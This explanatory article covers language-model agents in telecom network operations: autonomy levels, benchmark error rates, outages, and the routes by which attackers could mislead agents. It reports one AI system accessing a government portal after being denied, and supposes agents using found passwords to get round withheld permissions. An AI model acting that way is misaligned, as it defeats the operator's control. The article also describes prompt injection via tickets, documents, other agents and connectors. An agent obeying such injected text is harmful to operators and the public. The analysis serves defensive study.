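# Safety and certification of language models in telecom network operations

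## What do language models do in running a telecom network?

Network operations is the daily work of monitoring, repairing and configuring a telecom network. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now explain faults, draft configuration changes and, at a few operators, start repairs. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as a program that searches logs or one that changes a router's settings.

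A mobile network consists of a radio access network, a transport network and a core. The radio access network (RAN) is made up of the antennas and base stations that exchange signals with phones. The transport network carries traffic between the base stations and the core through fibre, microwave links and routers. The core checks who each subscriber is, keeps track of their phone and connects its calls and data sessions. Management software collects telemetry (logs, alarms, counters and traces) from all this equipment and sends configuration back to it. Staff monitor the network from a network operations centre. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), a guide from an industry association of operators and their suppliers, classes nearly all work that doesn't require a site visit as operations-centre work, from analysing faults to dispatching technicians and operating equipment remotely.

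Much of that desk work depends on text, so a language model could help with it. In their research survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out that the context an engineer needs is often in work orders, manuals and handover notes, scattered over many tools under inconsistent names.

### One fault, from alarm to repair

Suppose an engineer changes the configuration of a transport router one night and mistypes a range of addresses, so that twelve base stations behind the router can no longer reach the core. Faults like this are common. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* (autonomous networks) attributes the overwhelming majority of outages to human error during changes, though it gives no figure.

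Alarms pile up in the operations centre, several for each station. None of them mentions the router, which is working as configured. An engineer notices that the twelve stations share a router, opens the change log, finds last night's entry and compares the configuration before and after. She looks up the written procedure for undoing a change, writes the command that restores the old address range and asks a colleague to approve it. Then she applies it, watches the traffic come back and closes the ticket. Most of the time goes into finding the right command, which takes a minute to type.

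An agent follows much the same steps. The management software sends the model the alarms as text. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Here, the call looks up how the twelve stations connect. Ordinary software runs the lookup and returns the result as text. The model then requests the change log, followed by the router's earlier configurations. It gets the procedure through retrieval, in which software searches the operator's documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The model uses all this to draft an explanation of the fault and a proposed change.

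Up to this point the model has only advised. A wrong answer wastes an engineer's time or misleads her, but the network stays as it was. If the operator has given the agent a tool that can write to routers, the model can also request the change it drafted, and the software will apply it. Otherwise, the draft waits on the engineer's screen. Whether the model can change the network depends on the tool's permissions, and the model itself may well be the same in both cases.

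Bilal and colleagues turn that permission into a definition. They describe an agent's authority as a rung $k$ on a ladder, and each rung as a triple:

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

The first term is the set of tools that only read, and the second is the set that can change something. $G_k$ is the set of gates, which are checks that no action may bypass, such as policy rules, human approval or a small trial rollout. The lowest rung is a read-only assistant. The next is an analyst that queries tools to diagnose faults, followed by a planner that drafts changes and may carry out limited ones. The top rung is a closed loop, automation that senses, decides and acts on the network without waiting for a person.

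Operators have put systems on several of these rungs. In *Bringing Agentic Power to Bear Across AT&T's Entire Business*, Markus (2025), chief data officer of the US carrier AT&T, describes a chain of agents much like the example. One agent locates the fault from telemetry, pulls the recent change logs, checks for known issues and opens a ticket. Another proposes a fix and writes the code for it, and a third compiles a record afterwards. An engineer watches throughout. Markus presents this as something an engineer can set up, and he reports no results from it.

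The Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO has a system in live use that recommends actions but does not carry them out. According to NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026), the system has analysed traffic and alarms from more than a million devices since 4 February 2026. It identifies suspected points of failure and recommends actions to maintenance engineers. In a press release, the company says that, by its own figures, the system cuts response time by more than half for complex failures that engineers used to analyse by hand.

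Deutsche Telekom has gone further in Germany with its RAN Guardian agent, which runs on Google's Gemini models and monitors the radio network during large events. The company says the agent autonomously triggered over 100 remediation actions at Christmas markets in its first month. However, BTW Media, a trade outlet, wrote at the launch that one component executes "approved recommendations", so a person may still have agreed to the actions, one by one or in advance.

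### Older automation

Telecom networks could make small repairs to themselves long before language models. Self-organising networks (SON) are control software that adjusts radio settings in response to measurements. For example, when a cell site goes down, neighbouring sites tilt their antennas or strengthen their signals to cover the gap. iTecSpec's *Concepts and background*, a web copy of a specification from the mobile standards body 3GPP, lists SON as one of several enablers of autonomous networks.

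A self-organising network takes in numbers and chooses among actions its designers defined, whereas a language model takes in free text and can write any request that its tools will accept. This makes a language model useful where nobody has written a rule yet. At NTT DOCOMO, preconfigured automation already handled failures with an established procedure, and the new system is for failures without one. Because an agent built on a language model reads free text, text from an untrusted source can mislead it. An antenna controller that receives only measurements does not have this weakness.

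Operators' announcements use the word "AI" for both language models and older kinds of automation, as two interviews reported by Reuters on 23 October 2026 show. AT&T's technology chief said the company has automated the analysis of trouble tickets to find likely fixes, and that in some cases the repair follows automatically. His counterpart at T-Mobile, another large US carrier, described its self-organising network, which is the older kind of automation. When Winter Storm Fern knocked out sites in January 2026, about two thirds of customers had coverage again after an hour and nine in ten after eight hours, most of them before the power came back. This result is impressive, but it isn't evidence about language models.

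Jeremy Legg of AT&T told Reuters that handing entire networks to autonomous AI is "years away", because complex network problems still need people. He also warned that outside software suppliers and AI agents bring security risks that no operator can solve alone. John Saw of T-Mobile said his company is spending more on monitoring and reacting to threats.

### How autonomous are networks now?

The industry usually rates network autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. TM Forum divides operational work into five tasks: intent (setting the goal), awareness (seeing what is happening), analysis (working out why), decision (choosing what to do) and execution (doing it). Each level is defined by which tasks people do, which software does and which they share. 3GPP divides the work between people and software in the same way for Levels 0 to 4, as iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous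 network levels* shows.

| Level | Name | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps with monitoring | All five tasks |
| 1 | Assisted | Runs repetitive subtasks that people configured in advance | Analyse, decide and set goals; share awareness and execution |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Executes alone; runs closed loops for specific units under fixed rules | Decide and set goals; share awareness and analysis |
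| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Handles awareness and execution alone; adjusts itself in certain domains under programmable policies | Set goals; share analysis and decisions |
| 4 | High autonomy | Handles everything from awareness to execution, in selected scenarios | Share in setting goals |
| 5 | Full autonomy | All five tasks, in all scenarios | None of the five |

In the router example, software at Level 2 would apply the restored configuration after an engineer had chosen it. At Level 4, the engineer would have specified only that the base stations must stay connected, and software would decide how to do that and make the changes.

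A level applies to a scenario, which is one kind of job in one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. A scenario can be narrow. Telecoms Tech News (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Australian operator NBN Co earned a Level 4 validation for service assurance of a single service in its fixed wireless network, covering a weather condition that bends radio signals. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause and carries out a fix, which it rolls back automatically if needed. No person intervenes "in the standard operational flow", but on-call staff still handle everything outside it.

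This is why the number of Level 4 certifications can rise quickly while operators' overall level of autonomy rises only slightly. In November 2026, TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* counted 53 Level 4 certifications across 20 operators, up from 15 across six operators a year earlier. Asia accounted for 87 per cent of them. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports a March 2026 TM Forum finding that most operators are between Levels 2 and 3. In the underlying survey, 21 per cent of respondents placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent the year before.

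Other estimates are lower. The consultancy Bain, which works with TM Forum on these scores, puts most operators at Level 1 to 2 over their whole operation, and an Accenture study cited by Fierce Network puts 79 per cent at Level 0 or 1. It is hard to say which estimate is right because TM Forum judged its own scoring tool too subjective and is reworking it. Bain's breakdown by type of work is more informative than the totals, though it relies on operators' self-assessments. Fault management averages 2.7. Network change management, the kind of work in which the address range was mistyped, averages 1.9 and is where operators have the most trouble automating.

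None of these scores measures the use of language models specifically. The TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies found that almost a third had introduced generative AI into network operations, while most were still planning to. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 13 language-model systems for network or IT operations with a real evaluation. One only read and summarised, seven diagnosed faults with tools, and five drafted changes or carried out limited ones. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance, and none completed the full sequence of proposing a change, having it independently verified, applying it and rolling it back. Operators surely run other systems that they have never written up, so these 13 are a minimum, but they are a fair guide to what people outside the companies can check.

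### Why a fault matters outside the network

Governments treat telecom as critical infrastructure because many other services stop working without it. An emergency call, for example, needs a working base station, a transport link and a core. A phone that gets no signal from its own operator can usually place the call over a rival's network. But if the twelve stations in the example keep transmitting after they lose the core, phones may stay attached to them, and the call fails. In July 2022, a configuration error during a core network upgrade at the Canadian operator Rogers cut off millions of customers for about a day. Many could not reach 911, and the country's Interac debit payments also went down.

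Card terminals, hospital staff, railways, remote controls for power grids and power-line repair crews all depend on the same telecom networks. NTT DOCOMO calls mobile networks critical social infrastructure and singles out communication during disasters, when faults are most frequent and engineers have the least time. Because so much depends on critical infrastructure, some laws, such as the European Union's, treat some AI used in it as high-risk.

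### Safety, security, assurance and certification

Suppose the operator now lets the agent restore the router by itself. Safety is about unintended harm. For example, the model might pick a saved configuration from the wrong month and disconnect forty more base stations, cutting off emergency calls for everyone near them. Security is about deliberate harm, such as an outsider getting the agent to change the wrong router. Callers would experience the same outage in both cases, but the operator needs different tests for each. A trial on a thousand past faults reveals a fair amount about safety but very little about security, because nobody was trying to fool the model in any of those faults.

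Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system meets its stated requirements. For example, the agent might be required to restore only configurations that have already run for a week without a fault, and to change only one router at a time. The evidence could include test results, the permissions on the agent's account and the log of a rehearsed rollback. The argument must include reasons to expect results from the test network to hold on the live one.

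In a survey of 130 operators, TM Forum (2026) found that 72 per cent believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14 per cent could produce evidence for it. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, says in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* that logs alone are not enough. An operator has to be able to reconstruct a decision: which agent acted, on what instructions, and whether it stayed within its permissions.

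Conformity assessment means checking a system against stated requirements, and either the company that built the agent or an independent body can do it. Certification is an independent body's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. It applies only to what the standard covers, as TM Forum's Level 4 certifications show. "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," Lupo told TelecomTV. The level definitions describe how much of a job software does but don't limit how often it may make wrong decisions, so an agent that sometimes restores the wrong configuration could still qualify as Level 4.

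In October 2026 TM Forum announced a separate Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, with the consultancy Accenture and ten founding operators. It requires evidence of how an operator's AI controls work in practice and how well they work. An operator that earned it for sound governance would still have to show that a given agent returns the right configuration for a given router.

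## How often do they go wrong when nobody is attacking?

In public tests from 2025 and 2026, language models usually noticed that a network was broken and often found the cause, but they seldom wrote a fully correct repair. They also reported faults in healthy networks. These tests are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of problems with known answers. They are the best public guide because operators publish few error rates from live networks. AI companies have released newer models since most of these tests, so the scores below may understate what current models can do.

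### Ordinary mistakes

In the earlier example, a mistyped address range on a router cut twelve base stations off from the core. An agent that tries to repair the router can make mistakes even if nobody misleads it.

A language model might write a command that the router doesn't have, in which case the router rejects it and nothing changes. Invented evidence can do more harm, because no device rejects it. General-purpose models sometimes make up counters, timers and protocol procedures, according to *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a model trained for telecom work. Clearly defined tools seem to make invalid requests rare. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gave agents more than 30 documented diagnostic tools, and only 0.7 per cent of the calls by OpenAI's GPT-5 failed.

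A valid command can still have the wrong effect. Suppose the correct range is 10.20.0.0/16 and the agent restores 10.20.0.0/17. The router accepts the /17 because it is a valid range, but it covers only half as many addresses. Any base stations in the other half stay cut off. The engineer's original typo was the same kind of mistake.

The agent can also identify the wrong cause. In an example from the TelecomGPT-R1 paper, a phone's download speed fell just as the phone moved from one cell to another. GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, attributed the drop to this handover. The actual cause was an antenna tilted too far towards the ground, which the model never checked for.

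Bilal and colleagues list outdated evidence among the failures that agents introduce into operations. Retrieval selects passages that resemble the question, and a procedure for last year's router software may resemble it as closely as the current one does.

Finally, a change that is right for one device can harm the network. For example, engineers may have since given part of the old address range to another site. Restoring the range would reconnect the twelve base stations, and the router's own configuration would look sensible, but some of the other site's traffic would go to the wrong place.

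### Finding the fault

Wang, Cornacchia and their colleagues built a benchmark called NIKA, which emulates a network, breaks something in it and lets an agent investigate. They ran 150 incidents twice for each of three models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did best. It detected a problem in 89 per cent of cases, located the fault in 69 per cent and identified the root cause in 55 per cent. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored 74, 36 and 22 per cent.

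GPT-5 often stopped too early when the symptoms were indirect. It would report an "unstable link" and leave the corrupted packets and overflowing queues unexplained. As the average network grew from 11 devices to 101, the models noticed faults about as often but became worse at locating and explaining them.

NIKA doesn't test repairs, and an emulator can't reproduce faults that appear only in specialised or very fast hardware. A system designed for one company's network may also do much better than a general agent. The NIKA paper cites BiAn, a system at Alibaba Cloud that located the faulty device with 95.5 per cent accuracy across 357 incidents. Alibaba hasn't published those incidents, so outsiders can't judge how difficult they were.

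Real investigations often begin with a ticket, and the ticket may be wrong. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026, *FaulT-Bench*) wrote 200 scenarios for eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices. They tested three agents: Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6; SADE, which gives the same model a set of troubleshooting playbooks; and ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls running GPT-5. Each agent ran every scenario three times.

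When a real fault existed and the ticket described it accurately, the agents scored between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1. Scores hardly changed when the ticket blamed the wrong device or cause, because the agents could see the real symptoms themselves. In 72 scenarios, however, the ticket reported a fault in a healthy network. The agents generally disproved the reported symptom, then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to blame.

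The researchers rewrote these 72 tickets in different styles without changing the networks. The table gives the share of completed runs in which each agent reported a fault anyway.

| Ticket about a healthy network | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, with a suspected cause | 24% | 11% | 16% | 17% |
| Non-technical, confident about a false cause | 20% | 7% | 20% | 16% |
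| Non-technical and vague | 32% | 20% | 39% | 31% |
| Non-technical and unsure, with no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% | 47% |

Tickets with nothing to check did far more damage than confident false claims, which did little because an agent could check them. Claude Code had the lowest error rate on technical tickets and the highest on tickets without identifiers, where it also ran out of turns in 49 per cent of runs. SADE's playbooks didn't help on the technical tickets either, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that the playbooks gave it more ways to find something to blame.

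At these rates, 100 technical tickets a day about healthy equipment would lead to 11 to 24 false diagnoses a day. An agent with permission to make changes might then try to repair equipment that works. The benchmark tests only the diagnosis, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some uncertainty to the scores.

### Writing the repair

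Language models can do small configuration jobs correctly. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) tested free chatbots on routing configurations for one predefined network. The researchers loaded each chatbot's first answer into emulated routers and compared the resulting routes with those from a manual configuration. ChatGPT produced fully working configurations, and Google's Gemini came close. Mistral's Le Chat invented material and left routes missing. The study covered only routing, not firewalls, access rules or finding errors in an existing network.

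Repair becomes much harder at the scale of a large operator. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, built 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 devices each. The average network has about 16,000 lines of configuration, and the faults typically affect less than 1 per cent of them. These faults can still violate as many as half of the network's requirements, such as "traffic from router A must reach this address range".

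Software called Batfish calculates where traffic would go under the repaired configuration. The researchers then count the broken requirements that the model fixed ($F$), those it left broken ($U$) and those that worked before and no longer do ($R$):

$$\text{fix score}=\frac{F}{F+U+R}\qquad \text{regression rate}=\frac{R}{F+U+R}$$

Suppose ten of a network's requirements are broken. A model restores eight of them but breaks two others, leaving four broken. Its fix score is 8/12, or 67 per cent, and its regression rate is 2/12, or 17 per cent.

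OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest fix score of the nine models, at 57.8 per cent, with a regression rate of 8.6 per cent. Claude 4.5 Opus had a lower fix score, 44.2 per cent, but also a lower regression rate, 3.5 per cent. A repair counted as fully successful only if it fixed everything and broke nothing. GPT-5.2 achieved this in 25.5 per cent of scenarios, the highest rate, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 24.3 per cent.

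These models had one attempt, plus one retry if the software couldn't read their answer. A working agent can look things up and correct itself, so Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave four models tools for reading and editing the same 231 networks. With the tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 33.9 per cent in the original test to 45.2 per cent, and its regressions fell from 12.8 to 4.4 per cent.

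The researchers then let the model check its edits with Batfish as it worked. Regressions fell to 1.3 per cent, but the fix score also fell, to 40.8 per cent, perhaps because the model became more reluctant to edit. It achieved its best fix score, 49.1 per cent, when it also received all the files at the start. Checking a change before it runs therefore prevents a good deal of damage, even when the model can't finish the repair. The tests didn't include the largest models of the time, and they used artificial configurations because operators keep their real ones secret.

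Tests that use data from live telecom networks give lower scores, though part of the drop may come from the marking. *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses records from agents that the equipment maker ZTE ran on commercial networks. It has 22,678 questions, including 983 on root causes and 983 on repairs, and the researchers tested eight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored highest on root causes, at 71.5 per cent, but only 4.7 per cent on repairs. ByteDance's Doubao-pro had the best repair score, at 30.7 per cent.

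Xiao and colleagues conclude that current models diagnose faults competently but fail at repairing them. However, they counted a repair as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. The reference repairs had improved service on a live network, but a different repair might have worked just as well and still scored zero. The 30.7 per cent is better read as the rate of agreement with ZTE's repairs than as the share of proposed repairs that would work.

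The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, found a similar weakness in 2025 with TeleYAML, which tests how well models turn an engineer's request into a structured configuration file. Powell's *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI* reports that every model scored below 30. The test doesn't measure what the file would do to a running network.

### What knowledge tests add

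Models have improved quickly at answering questions about telecom. When the GSMA launched its benchmarks in early 2025, it reported that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored below 75 per cent on TeleQnA, a multiple-choice test of telecom knowledge. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), a September follow-up to the paper of the same name by Wang, Wu and their colleagues, compares newer models on seven tests from the GSMA's leaderboard. They include TeleLogs, which covers the causes of slow 5G connections, and 3GPP-TSG, in which a model has to identify which working group is responsible for a passage from the mobile standards.

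| Model | TeleLogs | 3GPP-TSG | TeleQnA | Average of seven tests | Average without TeleTables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TelecomGPT-R1-27B | 99.0 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 89.6 | 90 |
| AT&T's OTel-LLM | 96.3 | 81.4 | 91.2 | 86.0 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.0 | 70.0 | 85.2 | 75.6 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 84.4 | 73.3 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 78.0 | 58.0 | 83.8 | 71.9 | 78 |

The last column matters because the paper's own model was scored on an easier version of TeleTables, a test of reading tables in standards. Without that test, its lead over AT&T's model disappears. Both telecom models remain about ten points ahead of the best general-purpose model, so specialised training seems to help.

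It is less clear how much TelecomGPT-R1 would help with an unfamiliar fault. It was trained on fault examples generated from explicit diagnostic rules, and similar rules determine the right answers in TeleLogs. A score of 99 per cent may partly show that the model has learned those rules.

Small gaps between models' scores mean little because some of the tests are short. In a January 2026 entry, the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* lists 1,000 questions for TeleQnA but only 100 each for TeleLogs, 3GPP-TSG and a mathematics test. With 100 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way. A more fundamental limitation is that none of these questions requires a model to decide whether to change a router.

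### The TelecomGPT exercise

At the 2025 Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, the GSMA and Khalifa University invited visitors to trick TelecomGPT, the university's telecom model, into agreeing with false statements. About 40 people took part, including developers, regulators and telecom executives. The exercise used 25 misinformation prompts on subjects such as radio frequencies and the history of mobile networks. One false claim was that 6G is already in commercial use.

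In *Building Trust in Telecom AI*, Bariah reports that the participants succeeded in "multiple cases". Of the successful prompts, 43.5 per cent fell into a miscellaneous group of plausible falsehoods, 20.5 per cent concerned history, 19.4 per cent frequencies and 13.3 per cent performance claims. Only 2.5 per cent relied on false authority, such as pretending to be the model's developer. Bariah nevertheless calls that approach powerful. It might have worked nearly every time the few times people tried it, but she doesn't say how many attempts they made in any category.

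For the same reason, the exercise gives no failure rate. Even if 43.5 per cent of successful prompts were miscellaneous, the model might have resisted nearly all such prompts. The participants were also trying to fool it, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary errors. In operations, too, an engineer can state something false in good faith, and the model may agree. Bariah warns that an engineer who relied on false frequency information might misconfigure a live network, but nobody in the exercise configured one. She recommends letting models check facts against trusted documents. The FaulT-Bench agents could check tickets against the network itself, and they coped well with confident false claims.

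### How small error rates add up

A repair takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil it. Suppose an agent needs twenty steps and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting all twenty right is

$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$$

So nearly one repair in five would contain a mistake. For 99 per cent of repairs to be free of mistakes, each of the twenty steps would have to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time.

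In practice, errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the network map at step two will probably get later steps wrong too. Up to 99 per cent of repairs could be free of mistakes if all the mistakes fell in the same few repairs, compared with 80 per cent if no repair had more than one. These figures don't account for any mistakes the agent notices and corrects.

The number of changes matters as well. An operator that makes 200 changes a day with an error rate of 0.5 per cent can expect

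$$200\times 0.005=1$$

bad change a day on average. With independent errors, about 63 per cent of days would have at least one. If the agent makes the same mistake on every router of a certain type, the operator could instead see a quiet month followed by thirty bad changes in one day. The average would be the same, but the second pattern is much more dangerous because many routers could fail together.

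An operator wouldn't start with problems as hard as those in the repair benchmark, where the best model fell short in about three out of four scenarios. It could restrict the agent to simple changes that engineers can easily reverse. But it would still need to demonstrate a 99.5 per cent success rate on those changes, which takes many trials.

### What one bad change can do

Most bad changes cause little harm, but a few cause disasters. People and conventional software, not AI, caused the two outages below, but an agent with permission to change the network could make similar mistakes.

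The Canadian regulator commissioned the consultancy Xona Partners to investigate the Rogers outage of 8 July 2022. Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade when its staff removed a filter from the routers that feed its core network. The filter had limited how much routing information could pass through. Without it, the information flooded the core routers, which had no protection against such an overload and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours.

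This was a valid command with a harmful effect elsewhere in the network. Rogers first rated the upgrade as high-risk, but its risk-assessment software changed the rating to low for the sixth phase because the earlier phases had succeeded. An operator could make the same mistake with an agent by treating a run of successful changes as proof that the next, different one is safe. The engineers struggled to diagnose the fault because their management network depended on the core that had failed. An agent that relied on the same connection would have lost its access too.

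The Optus outage of 18 September 2025 was much smaller, but it affected emergency calls. The Australian operator was upgrading a firewall, and the first step should have been to divert calls away from the equipment, but this wasn't done. Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus's board, found that Optus had given its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions and that the engineers had used the wrong procedure. Over roughly 14 hours, 455 calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, failed. Reports linked at least two deaths to the outage.

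Ordinary calls still worked, so the network looked healthy by most measures. An agent that retrieved the wrong procedure could make the same change and see normal traffic levels when it checked its work. It would have to test emergency calls to find the fault.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent that is competent at its task can also do something it has no permission to do. For example, TelecomTV reports that an AI system accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request had been denied. The outlet mentions no attacker. It lists the case among recent incidents in which agents took unexpected actions, and says these have drawn new attention to the risks of giving AI more autonomy.

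The case matters to operators because they control agents largely through permissions. If an agent can't log in to a router, it might use a password it finds in an old ticket or another tool with wider permissions, where a careful engineer would ask for access. Working around an obstacle is useful when a cable has failed, but it defeats the purpose of the restriction when an operator has deliberately withheld access.

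A single incident can't show how often this happens, and the benchmarks above don't measure it because they mainly score the diagnosis or the finished configuration. An agent that used somebody else's password to restore the router's correct address range would get full marks on a test that scored only the configuration.

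## Where can an attacker reach them, and how is the threat rated?

An attacker can change a router's settings without breaking into it if an agent with access will make the change for them. They only have to put the right text where the model will read it, and in network operations, many people write text that a model reads.

### The entry points

A system's attack surface is every interface and data path through which someone could attack it. *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), by Bose and Adyapak of the equipment maker Ericsson, describes many of these in telecom, from spoofed tickets to badly configured cloud accounts. The table builds on their survey and assumes an agent like the one in the router example, which reads tickets and logs and may also write to routers. The last column gives plausible effects, not recorded incidents.

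| Entry point | Who can write to it | What the model can do with it | Worst plausible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | Engineers, anyone using a stolen staff account, and customers if they share the system | Treat the text as its task and call any tool it has | A change that cuts off a whole area |
| Operational text | Customers, contractors, suppliers, and outsiders who choose names that end up in logs | Use it as evidence, or mistake it for an instruction | A harmful router change that also blocks emergency calls |
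| Retrieved documents | Staff and suppliers who maintain manuals, and anyone who can edit the search index | Follow a false procedure | The same harmful repair at every site with that fault |
| Tool interfaces and connectors | Whoever builds, updates or hosts the tools | Choose tools by their descriptions and believe their results | False readings and wrong commands in several parts of the network |
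| Messages between agents | Other agents, and anyone who has misled one of them | Accept them as a colleague's findings or orders | A chain of agents that leaks logs and changes the network |
| Model interfaces | Any person or program with an access key, or anyone at all if the interface is open | Answer questions outside the usual application and its checks | Leaked subscriber data or configurations, or a copy of the model |
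| The platform that runs the model | Cloud administrators, intruders with their passwords, and other cloud customers if isolation fails | Run with altered instructions, memory or software | Control of the agent and every password it holds |

Operational text is the easiest of these to reach, because a customer can open a ticket without any special access. The platform is much harder to reach but gives an attacker far more. It also holds the agent's memory, which consists of notes the agent keeps from one task to the next, and false notes could influence its later work. Bose and Adyapak write that access to this memory is "effectively access to the network". That is true of an agent that can change routers. Access to a read-only agent's memory is less powerful but still serious, because an attacker can get the agent's information and bias its advice.

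Telecom data makes even a read-only agent worth attacking. Bose and Adyapak point out that an operator's logs record both people's movements and their communications over long periods. Removing the names gives little protection, because a person's pattern of movement can identify them.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its permissions to do something for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that contained the company's billing file. A user without access to that file named it as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

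A customer with no account on any router can still cause a change to one by writing a ticket. If an agent reads the ticket and takes a sentence in it as a reason to change the router, it sends a tool call. The router confirms that the agent's account has permission and applies the change. Every access check works correctly, but none of them covers where the idea for the change came from.

The compiler problem can be solved fairly cleanly by having the compiler use the permissions of whoever supplied the file name, so the user can't access the billing file. This is harder with a language model because the customer's words, the engineer's request and the operator's standing instructions all reach it as text in one long input. Software around the model can record who wrote each passage, but it usually can't tell which passages led to a given tool call.

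Bilal and colleagues argue that language stops being a harmless interface once people use it to operate tools such as monitoring systems, log stores, configuration repositories, network controllers and ticketing systems. An operator might split access to these tools among several teams but give one agent access to all of them. That agent could then act on the operator's behalf with more power than any single engineer.

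### Other agents and shared connectors

Suppose that in a chain of agents like AT&T's, the agent that writes the fix never sees the customer's ticket, only an earlier agent's conclusion that the router needs a different address range. If the ticket misled the earlier agent, the ticket's false claim now looks like a finding from inside the company.

*LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a survey, attributes this weakness to safety training, which prepares models for harmful requests from people but not from other models. It cites tests in which attacks through another agent succeeded against 82.4 per cent of models, compared with 52.9 per cent for attacks through retrieved documents and 41.2 per cent for attacks in the prompt itself. These percentages match 14, 9 and 7 models out of 17. They suggest that other agents are the most dangerous route, but they count vulnerable models,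 so they don't show how often a given message would succeed.

Connectors, the software that gives an agent access to a set of tools in a common format, can also spread a compromise. Many follow a general standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) favours a telecom version, TeleMCP, which covers the radio, transport and core networks with shared data models.

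They have a good practical reason. They tested an agent that checks a radio system's logs against standard test cases. When they put all the logs straight into the model's input, the agent got every case wrong. With a general-purpose connector the agent was accurate, but the model had to process more than 1.6 million tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. TeleMCP was as accurate with about 81 per cent fewer tokens, because it filters and structures the data first.

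An attacker who takes over a shared connector can reach the radio, transport and core networks if the connector holds passwords for all three. Separate accounts for each network would limit that damage, but text in a radio alarm could still mislead the agent into changing a transport router, because the agent can use both networks' tools in the same task.

The filtering is also a risk, because it determines what the model sees. In the router example, the engineer found the fault by comparing the base stations' alarms with the router's change log. That comparison is useful because the two records come from different places, but if both pass through one corrupted connector, they can agree and still be false. Gajjar and Shah call for research on protecting this kind of system from prompt injection.

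### Flaws inside the core

Research from July 2026 makes it hard to defend the assumption that outsiders can't reach the components inside a core network. Operators have traditionally treated this area as a trusted zone for that reason, and its components often exchange messages without strong encryption or proof of who sent them.

In *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built iFinder, a group of language-model agents that looks for flaws in core software. They began with 22 security problems already reported in two open-source cores. In 12 of these, a component accepted a malformed message. In eight, it accepted a correctly formatted message without checking whether the content made sense. In the other two, it set aside resources without checking that any were left. All 22 problems arose because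 components trusted whatever other components sent them.

The agents turned these cases into general patterns and searched seven open-source cores for more. Language models raise many false alarms in this kind of search, because a check missing from one piece of code may exist in another. iFinder therefore compared each suspected flaw with the whole procedure in the 3GPP standards and in the code. It then wrote a trial attack, ran it on a simulated network and revised it until it worked or the testing budget ran out.

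This uncovered 84 previously unknown flaws. Developers have confirmed 83 of them, and 81 have entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News, the seven cores were two 4G and five 5G versions from five software projects.

Lin and colleagues found far fewer flaws when they tried their attacks on two commercial 5G cores, and only three were exploitable. Two of these could disrupt service in one of the cores. The third affected both cores and is more serious because it lets an attacker redirect the data that a subscriber sends. One vendor has fixed it, and the other was still working on it when the paper came out. The figure of 84 is therefore of little use for judging how exposed a large operator is, but it is worrying that both commercial cores had the worst flaw.

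An attacker still has to reach an internal interface to use any of this. Lin and colleagues consider two ways in. A cloud misconfiguration can expose the interface to the internet, or an attacker with an ordinary phone and a valid SIM can hide internal messages inside normal data traffic. The second method was feasible against five of the seven open-source cores. *The 5G Titanic* (Shaik, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, traces this route to misconfigured routing and missing filters in the component that forwards users' traffic. Shaik's laboratory cores had standard configurations and no custom firewalls, and he knew their addresses in advance, so a carefully filtered network would be harder to enter.

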